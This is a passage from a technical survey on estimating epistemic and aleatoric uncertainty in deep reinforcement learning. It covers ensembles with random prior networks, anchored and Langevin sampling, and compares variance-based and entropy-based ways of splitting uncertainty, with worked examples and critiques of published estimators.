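where $q$ is the learned distribution and $p(\theta)$ the prior. The first term grows with the amount of data, so the spread can shrink. In the single-weight example this method gives the exact variances of 2.5 and 0.0025, because the true posterior is itself normal. After training, a fresh draw of $\varepsilon$ yields a complete weight sample at almost no cost.

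The method treats weights as independent, which causes errors when they are correlated in the posterior. Suppose the data mainly determine the sum of two weights, and in the exact posterior each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19. The variance of the sum is then 0.38 instead of 0.2, and the variance of the difference, which might decide the prediction in a state unlike the data, is 0.38 instead of 3.8. The approximation no longer distinguishes what the data determine from what they leave open, and an agent needs that distinction for exploration.

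### Ensembles trained on resampled data

An ensemble trains several networks instead of learning a distribution over individual weights. In the most basic version, a deep ensemble, the networks train on the same data but differ in their random initial weights and the order of training batches. Bootstrapped DQN also varies the data. When the agent stores a new transition, it flips a coin for each of the $K$ networks to decide whether that network trains on it. Each network computes bootstrapped targets from its own predictions. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one network at random and acts greedily on its value estimates until the episode ends.

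Resampling estimates how much the predictions would have changed if the agent had collected somewhat different experience. The spread of predictions across networks shrinks with more data. Zanger and colleagues' ensembles also mix different representations of the return distribution. Training compute and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks, $K$, although the networks can train in parallel. Small ensembles give noisy uncertainty estimates. If the predictions are normally distributed across networks, a variance computed from $K$ of them has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 47% for ten networks and 32% for twenty.

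Resampling cannot reveal uncertainty when all the observations agree. Suppose the gambling machine from the first section has lost ten times out of ten. Every resampled data set contains only zeros, so every network learns to predict 0 and the epistemic variance is 0. But with a flat prior over the chance of winning, the exact posterior for the average payout has a mean of 0.83 points and a standard deviation of 0.77. Osband and colleagues show the same failure in a small regression with ten points of value 0 on the left and one point of value 5 on the far right. The resampled networks' predictions vary widely to the right of the data, but to the left they all stay at 0 with almost no spread, however far the input is from the data.

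In games where rewards are rare, this is normal for a new agent, which may receive only zero rewards for thousands of episodes.

### Why a fixed random prior keeps members apart

The remedy of Osband and colleagues is to give each ensemble member a second network with random weights that never train. Member $k$ predicts the sum

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a),$$

where $f_k$ is the trainable network, $p_k$ the fixed one and $\beta$ a scale that the user chooses. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the targets. Two members then differ by

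$$Q_j - Q_k = (f_j - f_k) + \beta\,(p_j - p_k).$$

Training fits both sums to similar targets where there are data, so the trainable parts cancel the difference between the fixed parts there. The loss does not enforce this cancellation elsewhere.

The linear case shows how much spread remains. Take two states with a separate weight for each, and let the agent visit state A $n$ times and state B never. Each member gets its own prior values $p_k(A)$ and $p_k(B)$ with variance $\lambda$, its own copy of the targets with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a penalty of $\sigma^2/\lambda$ on the squared trainable weights. With $\beta=1$ and noisy targets $\tilde y_i$, training gives

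$$Q_k(A) = \frac{\sum_i \tilde y_i/\sigma^2 + p_k(A)/\lambda}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\lambda}, \qquad Q_k(B) = p_k(B).$$

The variance across members is $1/(n/\sigma^2 + 1/\lambda)$ at A and $\lambda$ at B. These equal the posterior variances of Bayesian linear regression. With $\sigma^2=25$ and $\lambda=100$, the variance at A is 2.44 after 10 visits and 0.0025 after 10,000, while the variance at B stays at 100.

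A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training at A also changes $f_k$ at B, and the exact result no longer applies. The spread at B could disappear if $f_k$ cancelled $p_k$ there too. Usually the cancellation is incomplete, and the remaining prior values also encourage exploration. If the prior values of two actions in an unseen state are independent standard normal draws, the larger averages 0.56, which can lead a greedy agent to that state even if it has never received a reward.

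### Anchored ensembles

Anchored ensembles put the randomness into the weights instead of the output. Before training, each member $k$ draws a set of anchor weights $\theta_k^{\mathrm{anc}}$ from the prior. Training then adds a penalty for moving away from them:

$$\text{loss}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_{k,i})^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda}\,\|\theta_k - \theta_k^{\mathrm{anc}}\|^2.$$

Ordinary weight decay is the special case in which every anchor is zero, and its solution is the single most probable set of weights (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). Drawing the anchors at random gives a different solution for each draw, so the general method is called randomized MAP sampling. The first version, in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018), used the initial weights as anchors. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) draws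 the initial weights and anchors separately, so that the initial weights can suit the optimizer while the anchors represent the prior.

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) shows that drawing anchors from the prior recovers the posterior exactly for perfectly correlated weights and for weights that the data do not constrain. In other cases the spread can be far too small. For a single weight with $\sigma^2=25$, $\lambda=100$ and ten observations, the members have a variance of 0.06, against an exact value of 2.44. The anchors supply only the part of the posterior variance that comes from the prior, which is small here. Adding noise to each member's targets restores the missing variance. *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles* (2018) describes adding noise to either the targets or the penalty.

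Clements and colleagues use randomized MAP sampling with the quantile loss. Their agent trains three networks, one to learn values and two as weight samples.

### The chain experiment

Osband and colleagues compared several of these methods in an environment that is hard to solve without persistent exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and the only positive reward, worth 1, is at the far right. Moving right at every step earns 0.99 in total, and every other policy earns zero or less. The action that moves the agent right varies between states in a fixed random pattern, so the agent cannot succeed by always choosing the same action. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the reward, which is about a million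 for $N=20$.

The main comparison used ensembles of 20 small networks, five random seeds, grid sizes $N$ from 5 to 60 and up to 500,000 episodes. One ensemble used only resampling, one also pulled each network's weights toward their initial values (much like anchoring), and one added fixed prior networks. All three learned much faster than a DQN that takes occasional random actions, but only the ensemble with prior networks could handle the large grids, with a learning time that grew roughly as $N^3$. Dropout failed to scale even after tuning of the drop rate and of how often the agent draws a new dropout pattern. NoisyNet, a variational method that learns how much noise to add to the weights, also failed to scale.

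The weak result for pulling weights toward their initial values is surprising because in a linear model this method is equivalent to using a prior network. Osband and colleagues suggest that in a large network a penalty on thousands of weights has little control over the few outputs that matter, whereas a prior network acts on the outputs directly.

They repeated the comparison on a harder control task, in which the agent has to swing up a pole from a hanging position. The agent receives a penalty for every movement and a reward only while the pole is upright, balanced and centred. The ensemble with prior networks was the only method to earn any positive reward. Its success depended on $\beta$, because with small values the agent ended up standing still, and with large values it took longer to unlearn its priors. Prior networks also improved performance in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*,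 where hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. That experiment used three seeds per setting.

These tasks all have rare rewards, where resampling alone fails, so they show the benefit of a prior at its largest. They also measure whether the members disagree enough to reach the reward, so an ensemble whose variance is ten times too large in every state could still pass.

### Sampling with a single network

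The cost of ensembles has motivated several ways of getting weight samples from one network. The simplest is to be Bayesian only about the last layer. The earlier layers turn a state into a list of features $\phi$, and the last layer is then a linear regression with an exact normal posterior. Its covariance is

$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi + \frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the stored transitions and $I$ is the identity matrix. The epistemic variance of a prediction is $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$, and drawing a weight sample only means drawing a new last layer. The method takes the features as given. If the earlier layers map an unvisited room to the same features as a room with a thousand visits, both get the same low variance.

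Langevin sampling changes the optimizer instead. It adds normal noise $\varepsilon_t$ to every gradient step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\varepsilon_t.$$

If $L$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior and the step size $\eta$ is small, the weights keep moving randomly through the posterior instead of settling at its peak, and snapshots taken far enough apart serve as weight samples. For the single weight with ten observations, a step size of 0.1 gives a long-run variance of 2.55, close to the exact 2.5. Training code usually averages the loss over the data instead of summing it. With an averaged loss, the same formula gives a variance of about 25 for any number of observations, as dropout does, so the noise must be reduced by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

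*Langevin DQN* (2020) showed that a single network trained in this way can solve the chain task with a fixed number of updates per episode. *Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) combined the noise with Adam, a standard optimizer, and reported results similar to or better than leading methods on several Atari games that require hard exploration. *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) applies the idea to a network that predicts return distributions, so each snapshot gives a complete distribution. In all of these agents, the targets keep moving as the agent learns, so the posterior keeps changing and the weights may lag behind it.

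Epistemic neural networks put many of these methods into one notation. The network receives a random index $z$ along with its input $x$, and its prediction is $f_\theta(x,z) + g(x,z)$, where $g$ is a fixed prior function. Each value of $z$ selects one plausible function, and training reduces the average loss over random draws of $z$. If $z$ is a number from 1 to $K$ that selects a separate network, the result is an ensemble with prior networks. If one network handles all values of $z$, the members share most of their weights and need less compute.

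The choice of prior then matters a great deal. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the exploration algorithm DEVOTE, fitted a curve to separate clusters of points. With ten members, the uncertainty collapsed between the clusters both for a plain ensemble and for one with the usual random prior networks. The outputs of these prior networks were close to straight lines, which a trained network can easily cancel everywhere once it has cancelled them at a few points. The paper replaced the prior networks with sums of random cosine waves, which approximate a Gaussian process (a prior that specifies directly how similar the outputs for nearby inputs should be). For such a prior with unit variance and length scale $\ell$, the variance at distance $r$ from a single noiseless observation is $1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$.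 It reaches 22% of its full value at half a length scale and 98% at two. The user therefore has to decide how far an observation's influence should extend, and there is no obvious way to measure that distance for raw pixels.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Explicit ensembles are still the usual choice. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls them arguably the most popular tool, and uses 5 to 10 networks because going beyond 10 brought no appreciable improvement. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an ensemble of quantile networks to estimate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) puts ensemble approximations that use fewer computing resources in a separate category from full ensembles, dropout, Bayesian networks and last-layer methods.

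*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* directly compares methods on a small regression problem. The training data are 300 noisy points in a ring around an empty hole. The paper measures disagreement as the information, in nats, that an observation would give about the weights, so it should be high in the hole and low on the ring. The last row is the paper's own method, which gives the real data points random importance and adds synthetic points drawn from a prior.

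| Method | In the hole | On the ring | Training time for 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.7 s |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.1 s |
| Deep ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 6.9 s |
| Resampled ensemble with random priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 5.4 s |
| Dirichlet process networks | 1.41 | 0.18 | 5.9 s |

Bayes by Backprop shows slightly less disagreement in the hole than on the ring, the kind of error to expect from treating weights as independent. Dropout requires the least computation and correctly shows more disagreement in the hole. The value in the last row is high partly because of the test's design, in which the synthetic points cover the hole and their values vary more widely than the real data. A higher value there is not necessarily more accurate, since the comparison includes no exact posterior.

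The same paper tests methods on the chain task, now known as DeepSea, with a grid of size 20 and ten seeds per method. The ensemble of 20 networks with random priors needed about 5,210 episodes to solve it. The Dirichlet process agent, which trains one network on real and synthetic transitions, solved it with every seed in about 600 episodes and used a twentieth of the computing time. A Bayesian last layer failed with all ten seeds, as did the Dirichlet process agent without its synthetic transitions. The Dirichlet process agent's failure is further evidence that varying the importance of real data is not enough when all the rewards so far are zero.

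The size of the advantage is less certain. The author was testing his own method, and the synthetic rewards ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 was the exact size of the hidden reward. The synthetic states also came from a complete list of the grid's states, which an agent that learns from images would not have.

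## Splitting the total variance

Evaluating several weight samples on one state and action gives a table with a row for each sample and a column for each quantile. The values vary between rows because the weights differ, and within a row because returns are random. The variance of the whole table therefore combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It splits into three terms, and published methods classify the third differently.

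### Three terms

Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the value of quantile $i$ under weight sample $\theta$, with $N$ quantiles in total. The split uses three averages. The row average $m(\theta)$ is the Q-value under one weight sample, the column average $\bar y_i$ is the mean of one quantile over the posterior, and $\mu$ is the average of the whole table. Each entry then satisfies

$$y_i(\theta) - \mu = \big(m(\theta)-\mu\big) + \big(\bar y_i - \mu\big) + r_i(\theta),$$

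where the remainder is $r_i(\theta) = y_i(\theta) - m(\theta) - \bar y_i + \mu$. Now square both sides and average over the table. The cross products vanish because the remainder averages to zero along every row and every column, and because the other two parts have mean zero and vary independently of each other. This leaves

$$\mathrm{var}_{\theta,i}(y_i(\theta)) = \underbrace{\mathrm{var}_\theta(m(\theta))}_{V_{\text{mean}}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{var}_i(\bar y_i)}_{V_{\text{spread}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,i}\big[r_i(\theta)^2\big]}_{V_{\text{int}}}.$$

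$V_{\text{mean}}$ measures disagreement about the Q-value, and $V_{\text{spread}}$ is the variance of the averaged quantiles. The interaction term $V_{\text{int}}$ measures disagreement about the shape of the return distribution after differences in the mean are removed.

Suppose the posterior consists of two equally likely weight samples with quantiles A = (2, 4, 6) and B = (4, 8, 12). Their means are 4 and 8, so $V_{\text{mean}} = 4$. The averaged quantiles are 3, 6 and 9, so $V_{\text{spread}} = 6$. The remainders are 1, 0, −1 for A and −1, 0, 1 for B, so $V_{\text{int}} = 4/6 \approx 0.67$. The three terms add to 10.67, the variance of all six numbers.

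For Gaussian heads, the interaction term is the variance of the predicted standard deviation across weight samples. The same formula applies to A and B because B has the same shape as A at twice the scale. The variance of their standard deviations, 1.63 and 3.27, is 0.67.

### Where the interaction term goes

Clements and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of each quantile across weight samples, averaged over the quantiles. Since $y_i(\theta) - \bar y_i = (m(\theta)-\mu) + r_i(\theta)$, this equals $V_{\text{mean}} + V_{\text{int}}$. Their aleatoric uncertainty is $V_{\text{spread}}$.

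The more common choice is the law of total variance, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply to Bayesian neural networks:

$$\mathrm{var}(y) = \mathrm{var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{var}(y\mid\theta)\big].$$

Here the epistemic part is $V_{\text{mean}}$ alone. The aleatoric part is the average variance within a row, $V_{\text{spread}} + V_{\text{int}}$.

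Charpentier and colleagues use the same pattern for DQNs with Gaussian heads, taking the average predicted spread as the aleatoric part. However, their formula averages $\sigma_k$, while the law of total variance requires the average of $\sigma_k^2$. If $\sigma_k$ is a standard deviation, squaring its average drops the interaction term and gives 6 for A and B instead of 6.67.

Hoel and colleagues also leave it out of their criteria for Ensemble Quantile Networks. They set one threshold on the variance of the averaged quantiles and another on the variance of the mean returns.

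The choice matters little for A and B, but a great deal when weight samples give the same mean but different risk. If instead A = (−1, 0, 1) and B = (−10, 0, 10), both means are 0, the averaged quantiles are −5.5, 0 and 5.5, and the three terms are 0, 20.17 and 13.5.

| Method | Epistemic, means 4 and 8 | Aleatoric, means 4 and 8 | Epistemic, both means 0 | Aleatoric, both means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
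| Clements and colleagues | 4.67 | 6.00 | 13.50 | 20.17 |
| Law of total variance | 4.00 | 6.67 | 0 | 33.67 |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 20.17 |

More data would show whether A or B is right, so the 13.5 is reducible and should count as epistemic if the uncertainty concerns the whole return distribution. An untrained network is a stronger example. Suppose its 50 outputs are independent across weight samples, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $V_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.02, $V_{\text{spread}}$ is 0 and $V_{\text{int}}$ is 0.98. The law of total variance would class 98% of the variance as aleatoric, even though the network has not been trained on any returns.

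But the law of total variance has the advantage that its aleatoric part equals the expected value of the true variance. If the true distribution is equally likely to be (−1, 0, 1) or (−10, 0, 10), the true variance is either 0.67 or 66.67, and the aleatoric part is their mean, 33.67. The 20.17 that Clements and colleagues get is the variance of a distribution between the two, which neither weight sample predicts.

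The gambling machine that pays 10 points or nothing shows how the terms change with experience. With a flat prior over the chance of winning and a very large number of quantiles, they are:

| Pulls | Wins | $V_{\text{mean}}$ | $V_{\text{spread}}$ | $V_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.00 | 12.14 | 7.86 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.02 | 24.11 | 0.87 |

After 1,000 pulls the interaction term is about 35 times as large as $V_{\text{mean}}$. Quantiles near the median jump between 0 and 10 when the estimated odds change slightly, so the interaction term falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while $V_{\text{mean}}$ falls as $1/n$. An agent that maximizes only average payout has almost nothing left to learn about this machine, but Clements and colleagues' measure of epistemic variance is still 0.89.

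$V_{\text{mean}}$ suits an agent that compares actions by their mean returns, and $V_{\text{mean}} + V_{\text{int}}$ suits one whose decisions depend on risk. Once the quantiles are available, computing the three terms separately takes almost no extra computation and avoids having to choose between these measures in advance.

### Does one network overstate aleatoric uncertainty?

With a single quantile network, the obvious aleatoric estimate is the variance of its outputs. Clements and colleagues prove that this is too high on average, and the three-term split gives a short version of the proof. Within one row, $y_i(\theta) - m(\theta) = (\bar y_i - \mu) + r_i(\theta)$. Squaring this and averaging over quantiles and weight samples gives

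$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{var}_i(y_i(\theta))\big] = V_{\text{spread}} + V_{\text{int}} \;\ge\; V_{\text{spread}}.$$

The two sides are equal only if the distributions predicted by the weight samples differ by no more than a shift. For (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12), the variances are 2.67 and 10.67, which average 6.67, while the variance of their elementwise average, (3, 6, 9), is 6. An individual network's variance can still be below 6, as A's is.

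The proof measures the excess relative to $V_{\text{spread}}$, which is how the paper defines aleatoric uncertainty. If the posterior is correct, the variance from a single draw is an unbiased estimate of the environment's variance, because its expected value equals the posterior expectation of the true variance. A single draw does overstate the environment's variance when the posterior is poor, as it can be on unfamiliar states.

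### Estimating the parts from two networks

Averages over the whole posterior would take many networks. Clements and colleagues instead use two independent weight samples, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i(\theta_A)-y_i(\theta_B)\big)^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{cov}_i\big(y_i(\theta_A),\,y_i(\theta_B)\big).$$

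The difference between two independent draws of the same quantile has mean zero and twice the variance of a single draw. Half the squared difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of that quantile's variance, and averaging over quantiles gives an unbiased estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

For the covariance, write each output as its posterior average plus a deviation, $y_i(\theta) = \bar y_i + \varepsilon_i(\theta)$. Then

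$$\mathrm{cov}_i(y(\theta_A),y(\theta_B)) = \mathrm{var}_i(\bar y) + \mathrm{cov}_i(\bar y,\varepsilon(\theta_B)) + \mathrm{cov}_i(\varepsilon(\theta_A),\bar y) + \mathrm{cov}_i(\varepsilon(\theta_A),\varepsilon(\theta_B)).$$

The deviations have mean zero and the two draws are independent, so the last three terms average to zero, leaving only $V_{\text{spread}}$. Intuitively, a shape that both networks predict probably comes from the environment, because one that arises by chance from one network's weights should not appear in the other.

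For A = (2, 4, 6) and B = (4, 8, 12), the differences are 2, 4 and 6. Half their mean square is 9.33, and the covariance is 5.33. These values differ from 4.67 and 6, the exact values when A and B are the whole posterior, because two independent draws from that posterior will often be the same network twice:

| Networks drawn | Probability | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
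| A and A | 1/4 | 0 | 2.67 |
| A and B, in either order | 1/2 | 9.33 | 5.33 |
| B and B | 1/4 | 0 | 10.67 |
| Average | | 4.67 | 6.00 |

In practice the two networks are draws from a much larger posterior, so 9.33 and 5.33 are the appropriate estimates. Treating the available networks as the whole posterior understates their disagreement, just as dividing a sum of squares by $K$ instead of $K-1$ understates a sample variance. For $K$ independent networks, the unbiased estimates are $V_{\text{mean}}$ and $V_{\text{int}}$ each multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, and $V_{\text{spread}}$ minus $V_{\text{int}}/(K-1)$, with the uncorrected $V_{\text{int}}$ used in both places. With ten networks, the uncorrected epistemic variance is 10% too low on average.

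### Three claims about the estimators

Clements and colleagues state that $\tilde\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}$ and $\tilde\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}$ are unbiased, but their proof covers only their squares. Taking the square root introduces a downward bias whenever the squared estimate varies. In the example, the epistemic standard deviation is 0 half the time and 3.06 otherwise, for an average of 1.53. The correct value is $\sqrt{4.67} = 2.16$, so the estimate is 29% too low on average. The bias affects their agent, UA-DQN, which subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from an action's value.

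They also claim that the noise in both estimates goes to zero as the number of quantiles grows, as long as the network's outputs are uncorrelated across weight samples. The proof requires the squared differences to be uncorrelated, which is a stronger condition, although the two are equivalent for normally distributed outputs. The following table assumes 50 normally distributed outputs, each with variance 1 and with the same correlation between every pair. The total epistemic variance is 1 in every row.

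| Correlation between outputs | $V_{\text{mean}}$ | $V_{\text{int}}$ | Relative standard error of the epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 128% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 141% |

The assumption that makes two networks sufficient also implies that they hardly disagree about the Q-value. If an agent is unsure of the mean return, we would expect the networks to disagree mainly because one predicts higher returns than the other at every quantile. The outputs then move together, and 50 quantiles provide little more information than one. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that two networks that both overestimate every quantile would probably disagree too little. They appeal to a theoretical result for infinitely wide networks, and wider networks came closer to it in their experiment.

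The covariance can also be negative, which no variance can be. It equals

$$\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(y_i(\theta_A)-y_j(\theta_A)\big)\big(y_i(\theta_B)-y_j(\theta_B)\big),$$

and every product in this sum is zero or positive if both networks output their quantiles in increasing order. Quantile networks do not always do so. When a lower quantile level gets a higher value than the next one, the quantiles cross. With A = (2, 4, 6) and B = (6, 5, 4), the covariance is −1.33, and the aleatoric standard deviation does not exist.

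Replacing negative values with zero makes the estimate too high on average. Sorting the outputs first can distort it more. If two untrained networks each have 50 independent outputs of variance 1, their covariance is 0 on average, which matches $V_{\text{spread}}$. After sorting, both lists rise in nearly the same way, so the covariance is close to 1. Sorting would therefore make purely epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric. Averaging the covariance over more pairs of networks makes negative values rarer without introducing a bias.

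### Errors that all the networks share

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every network makes. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* gives the extreme case of an ensemble whose members start out identical, so that its epistemic variance is zero however wrong the predictions are. The paper therefore starts from the squared distance between the predicted quantiles and a bootstrapped target $\Theta$:

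$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,i}\big[(\Theta - y_i(\theta))^2\big] = (\Theta-\mu)^2 + \big(V_{\text{mean}} + V_{\text{int}}\big) + V_{\text{spread}}.$$

It adds the term $(\Theta-\mu)^2$ to the epistemic part, so that part is still high when a group of networks agrees on the wrong answer.

The drawback is that a single target is random. Averaged over targets, the new term equals the squared error of the predicted mean plus the variance of the target, and only the squared error is epistemic. For the fair gambling machine with a perfectly learned mean of 5, each payout of 0 or 10 lies 5 points away, so the "epistemic" part never falls below 25. The paper compensates by using the ratio of the epistemic part to the aleatoric part to rank transitions for replay. On its own, the "epistemic" part would fail as an uncertainty estimate for any noisy action.

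### Entropy and mutual information

Much of the literature on classifiers measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a distribution is $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin has 1. For continuous outcomes an integral replaces the sum. Depeweg and colleagues split the entropy of the averaged prediction as

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta)\big] + I(y;\theta).$$

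The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic part is the rest, which equals the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes this split as standard for choosing which data to label and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Mutual information can guide exploration because it equals the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior over weights from observing $y$. Depeweg and colleagues tested this by using it to choose training data for a Bayesian neural network on three small problems. On the hardest, a simulated two-dimensional system with complicated randomness, the network started from 7,500 transitions. Data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another because the dynamics there were harder to learn. After 150 rounds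 of data collection, choosing by mutual information gave an average test log-likelihood of 1.18, against 0.57 for choosing by total entropy. On the other two problems, mutual information helped when the noise level varied between inputs (−1.79 against −1.92), but hardly at all when the noise had two peaks (−2.04 against −2.06). Each result averages only five runs.

The split also depended on the method used to approximate the posterior. One approximation gave results similar to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, while standard variational inference did not. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that variational training of this type of model reconstructed the data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately.

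Unlike the variance of the means, mutual information picks up differences in shape, so *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) prefers it when weight samples disagree about where the peaks of a distribution lie. If two weight samples predict the equally likely returns (−1, 0, 1) and (−10, 0, 10), the mutual information is 0.67 bits although the means agree. But it would still be 0.67 bits if the second list were (−1.1, 0, 1.1) or (−1000, 0, 1000), since entropy doesn't depend on the distance between outcomes. This is a serious limitation when an agent's decisions depend on how much it might lose.

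Entropy is also awkward for quantile networks, whose outputs are separate points without a density. It suits Gaussian heads and C51, whose weight samples all assign probabilities to the same fixed returns. With Gaussian heads, however, the split depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten adds 3.3 bits to both the total and the aleatoric part but leaves the mutual information unchanged, so the epistemic share of the total can change without any further learning.

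### Objections to the entropy split

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) set out properties that an uncertainty measure should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them. With a uniform belief about the chance of success, which is supposed to represent complete ignorance, total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and only 0.28 epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner splits its belief equally between certain success and certain failure. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

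They also object that the epistemic part changes when a belief keeps its shape but shifts to different values. They report an epistemic value of 0.04 for a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 for one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect exists but is much smaller than they report.

Mutual information meets the requirement that epistemic uncertainty should not fall when a belief spreads out around the same mean. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Such a spread leaves the first term unchanged and cannot increase the second, because entropy is a concave function. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can violate the requirement, but their example moves from two separate points to a flat belief, which is not such a spread. *An Isotropic Approach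 to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats their claim.

That paper switches to a variance split, partly because the split is supposed to avoid all three problems. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) finds that variance passes the test of moving a belief but, like entropy, fails the test of complete ignorance. For a chance of success, the epistemic variance is only 0.083 under a flat belief but 0.25 under an even split between certain success and certain failure. Variance therefore solves the smallest of these problems but not the most important one.

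Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the parts should add up to the total. If total and epistemic uncertainty both start at their maximum on the same scale, the aleatoric part must start at zero, even if the environment is very noisy. The aleatoric part is only an estimate based on what the learner believes, so epistemic uncertainty distorts it. The same applies to variance, which is why the gambling machine's aleatoric figure rose with experience.

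Experiments in *An Isotropic Approach* show the distortion in image classifiers. As the training data grew from 1% to 100% of the available examples, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three out of four cases, although the noise in the data had not changed. Epistemic estimates stayed very low even for images shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels. On shapes absent from training, both estimates rose with an ensemble of ten networks, while almost only the epistemic one rose with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Each test combines an uncertainty measure with an approximate posterior, so the results cannot show which of the two caused an error. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Tomov and others, in which existing epistemic estimators did little better than chance once the data contained substantial noise.

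### The limits of a small ensemble

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite set of networks cannot produce some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, even if every weight sample is a perfect draw. Suppose two networks predict which of two outcomes will occur. The aleatoric part is zero only if both networks are certain. The epistemic part is then 0 bits if they agree and 1 bit if they disagree, and no value in between is possible. With $K$ networks, such gaps occur only where the aleatoric part is below $1/K$ bits. The paper proves this for two outcomes and relies on a conjecture, supported by simulations, for more than two.

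When predicted probabilities are near zero, the gap forces the aleatoric part to exceed the epistemic part. If one network gives an event no chance and the other gives it 1%, the aleatoric part is eight times the epistemic part, even though the networks disagree almost as much as they can while staying that confident. Large classifiers make many such confident predictions. In the experiments, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and the aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one at detecting images from classes left out of training. Larger ensembles increased the epistemic share, partly because mutual information computed from a few networks is too low on average, a bias that Christensen and colleagues adjust for. They do not claim that the gap is the only reason epistemic estimates shrink in large networks.

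The gap does not apply to the variance split for quantile networks. Two such networks can each predict a single return with certainty, and those returns can differ by any amount, so the aleatoric variance can be zero whatever the epistemic variance is.

### Replies to the critics

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) answers the complaint that the aleatoric estimate has no connection to the truth by giving a condition under which it is correct on average. A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all the inputs for which it makes the same prediction, its belief about the outcome probabilities matches how the true probabilities vary. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs, but it can still be wrong for each one. For example, a model that cannot tell a safe state from a risky one may be calibrated over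 the pair while overestimating the aleatoric uncertainty of the safe state and underestimating that of the risky one.

Another reply is that no single measure can suit every purpose. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives the aleatoric and epistemic parts from the expected loss of a prediction, for any loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Logarithmic loss gives entropy and mutual information. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) similarly identifies variance as the natural measure under squared error, and notes that researchers have studied uncertainty measures for regression much less than those for classification. On this view, the choice between variance and entropy depends on which errors matter.

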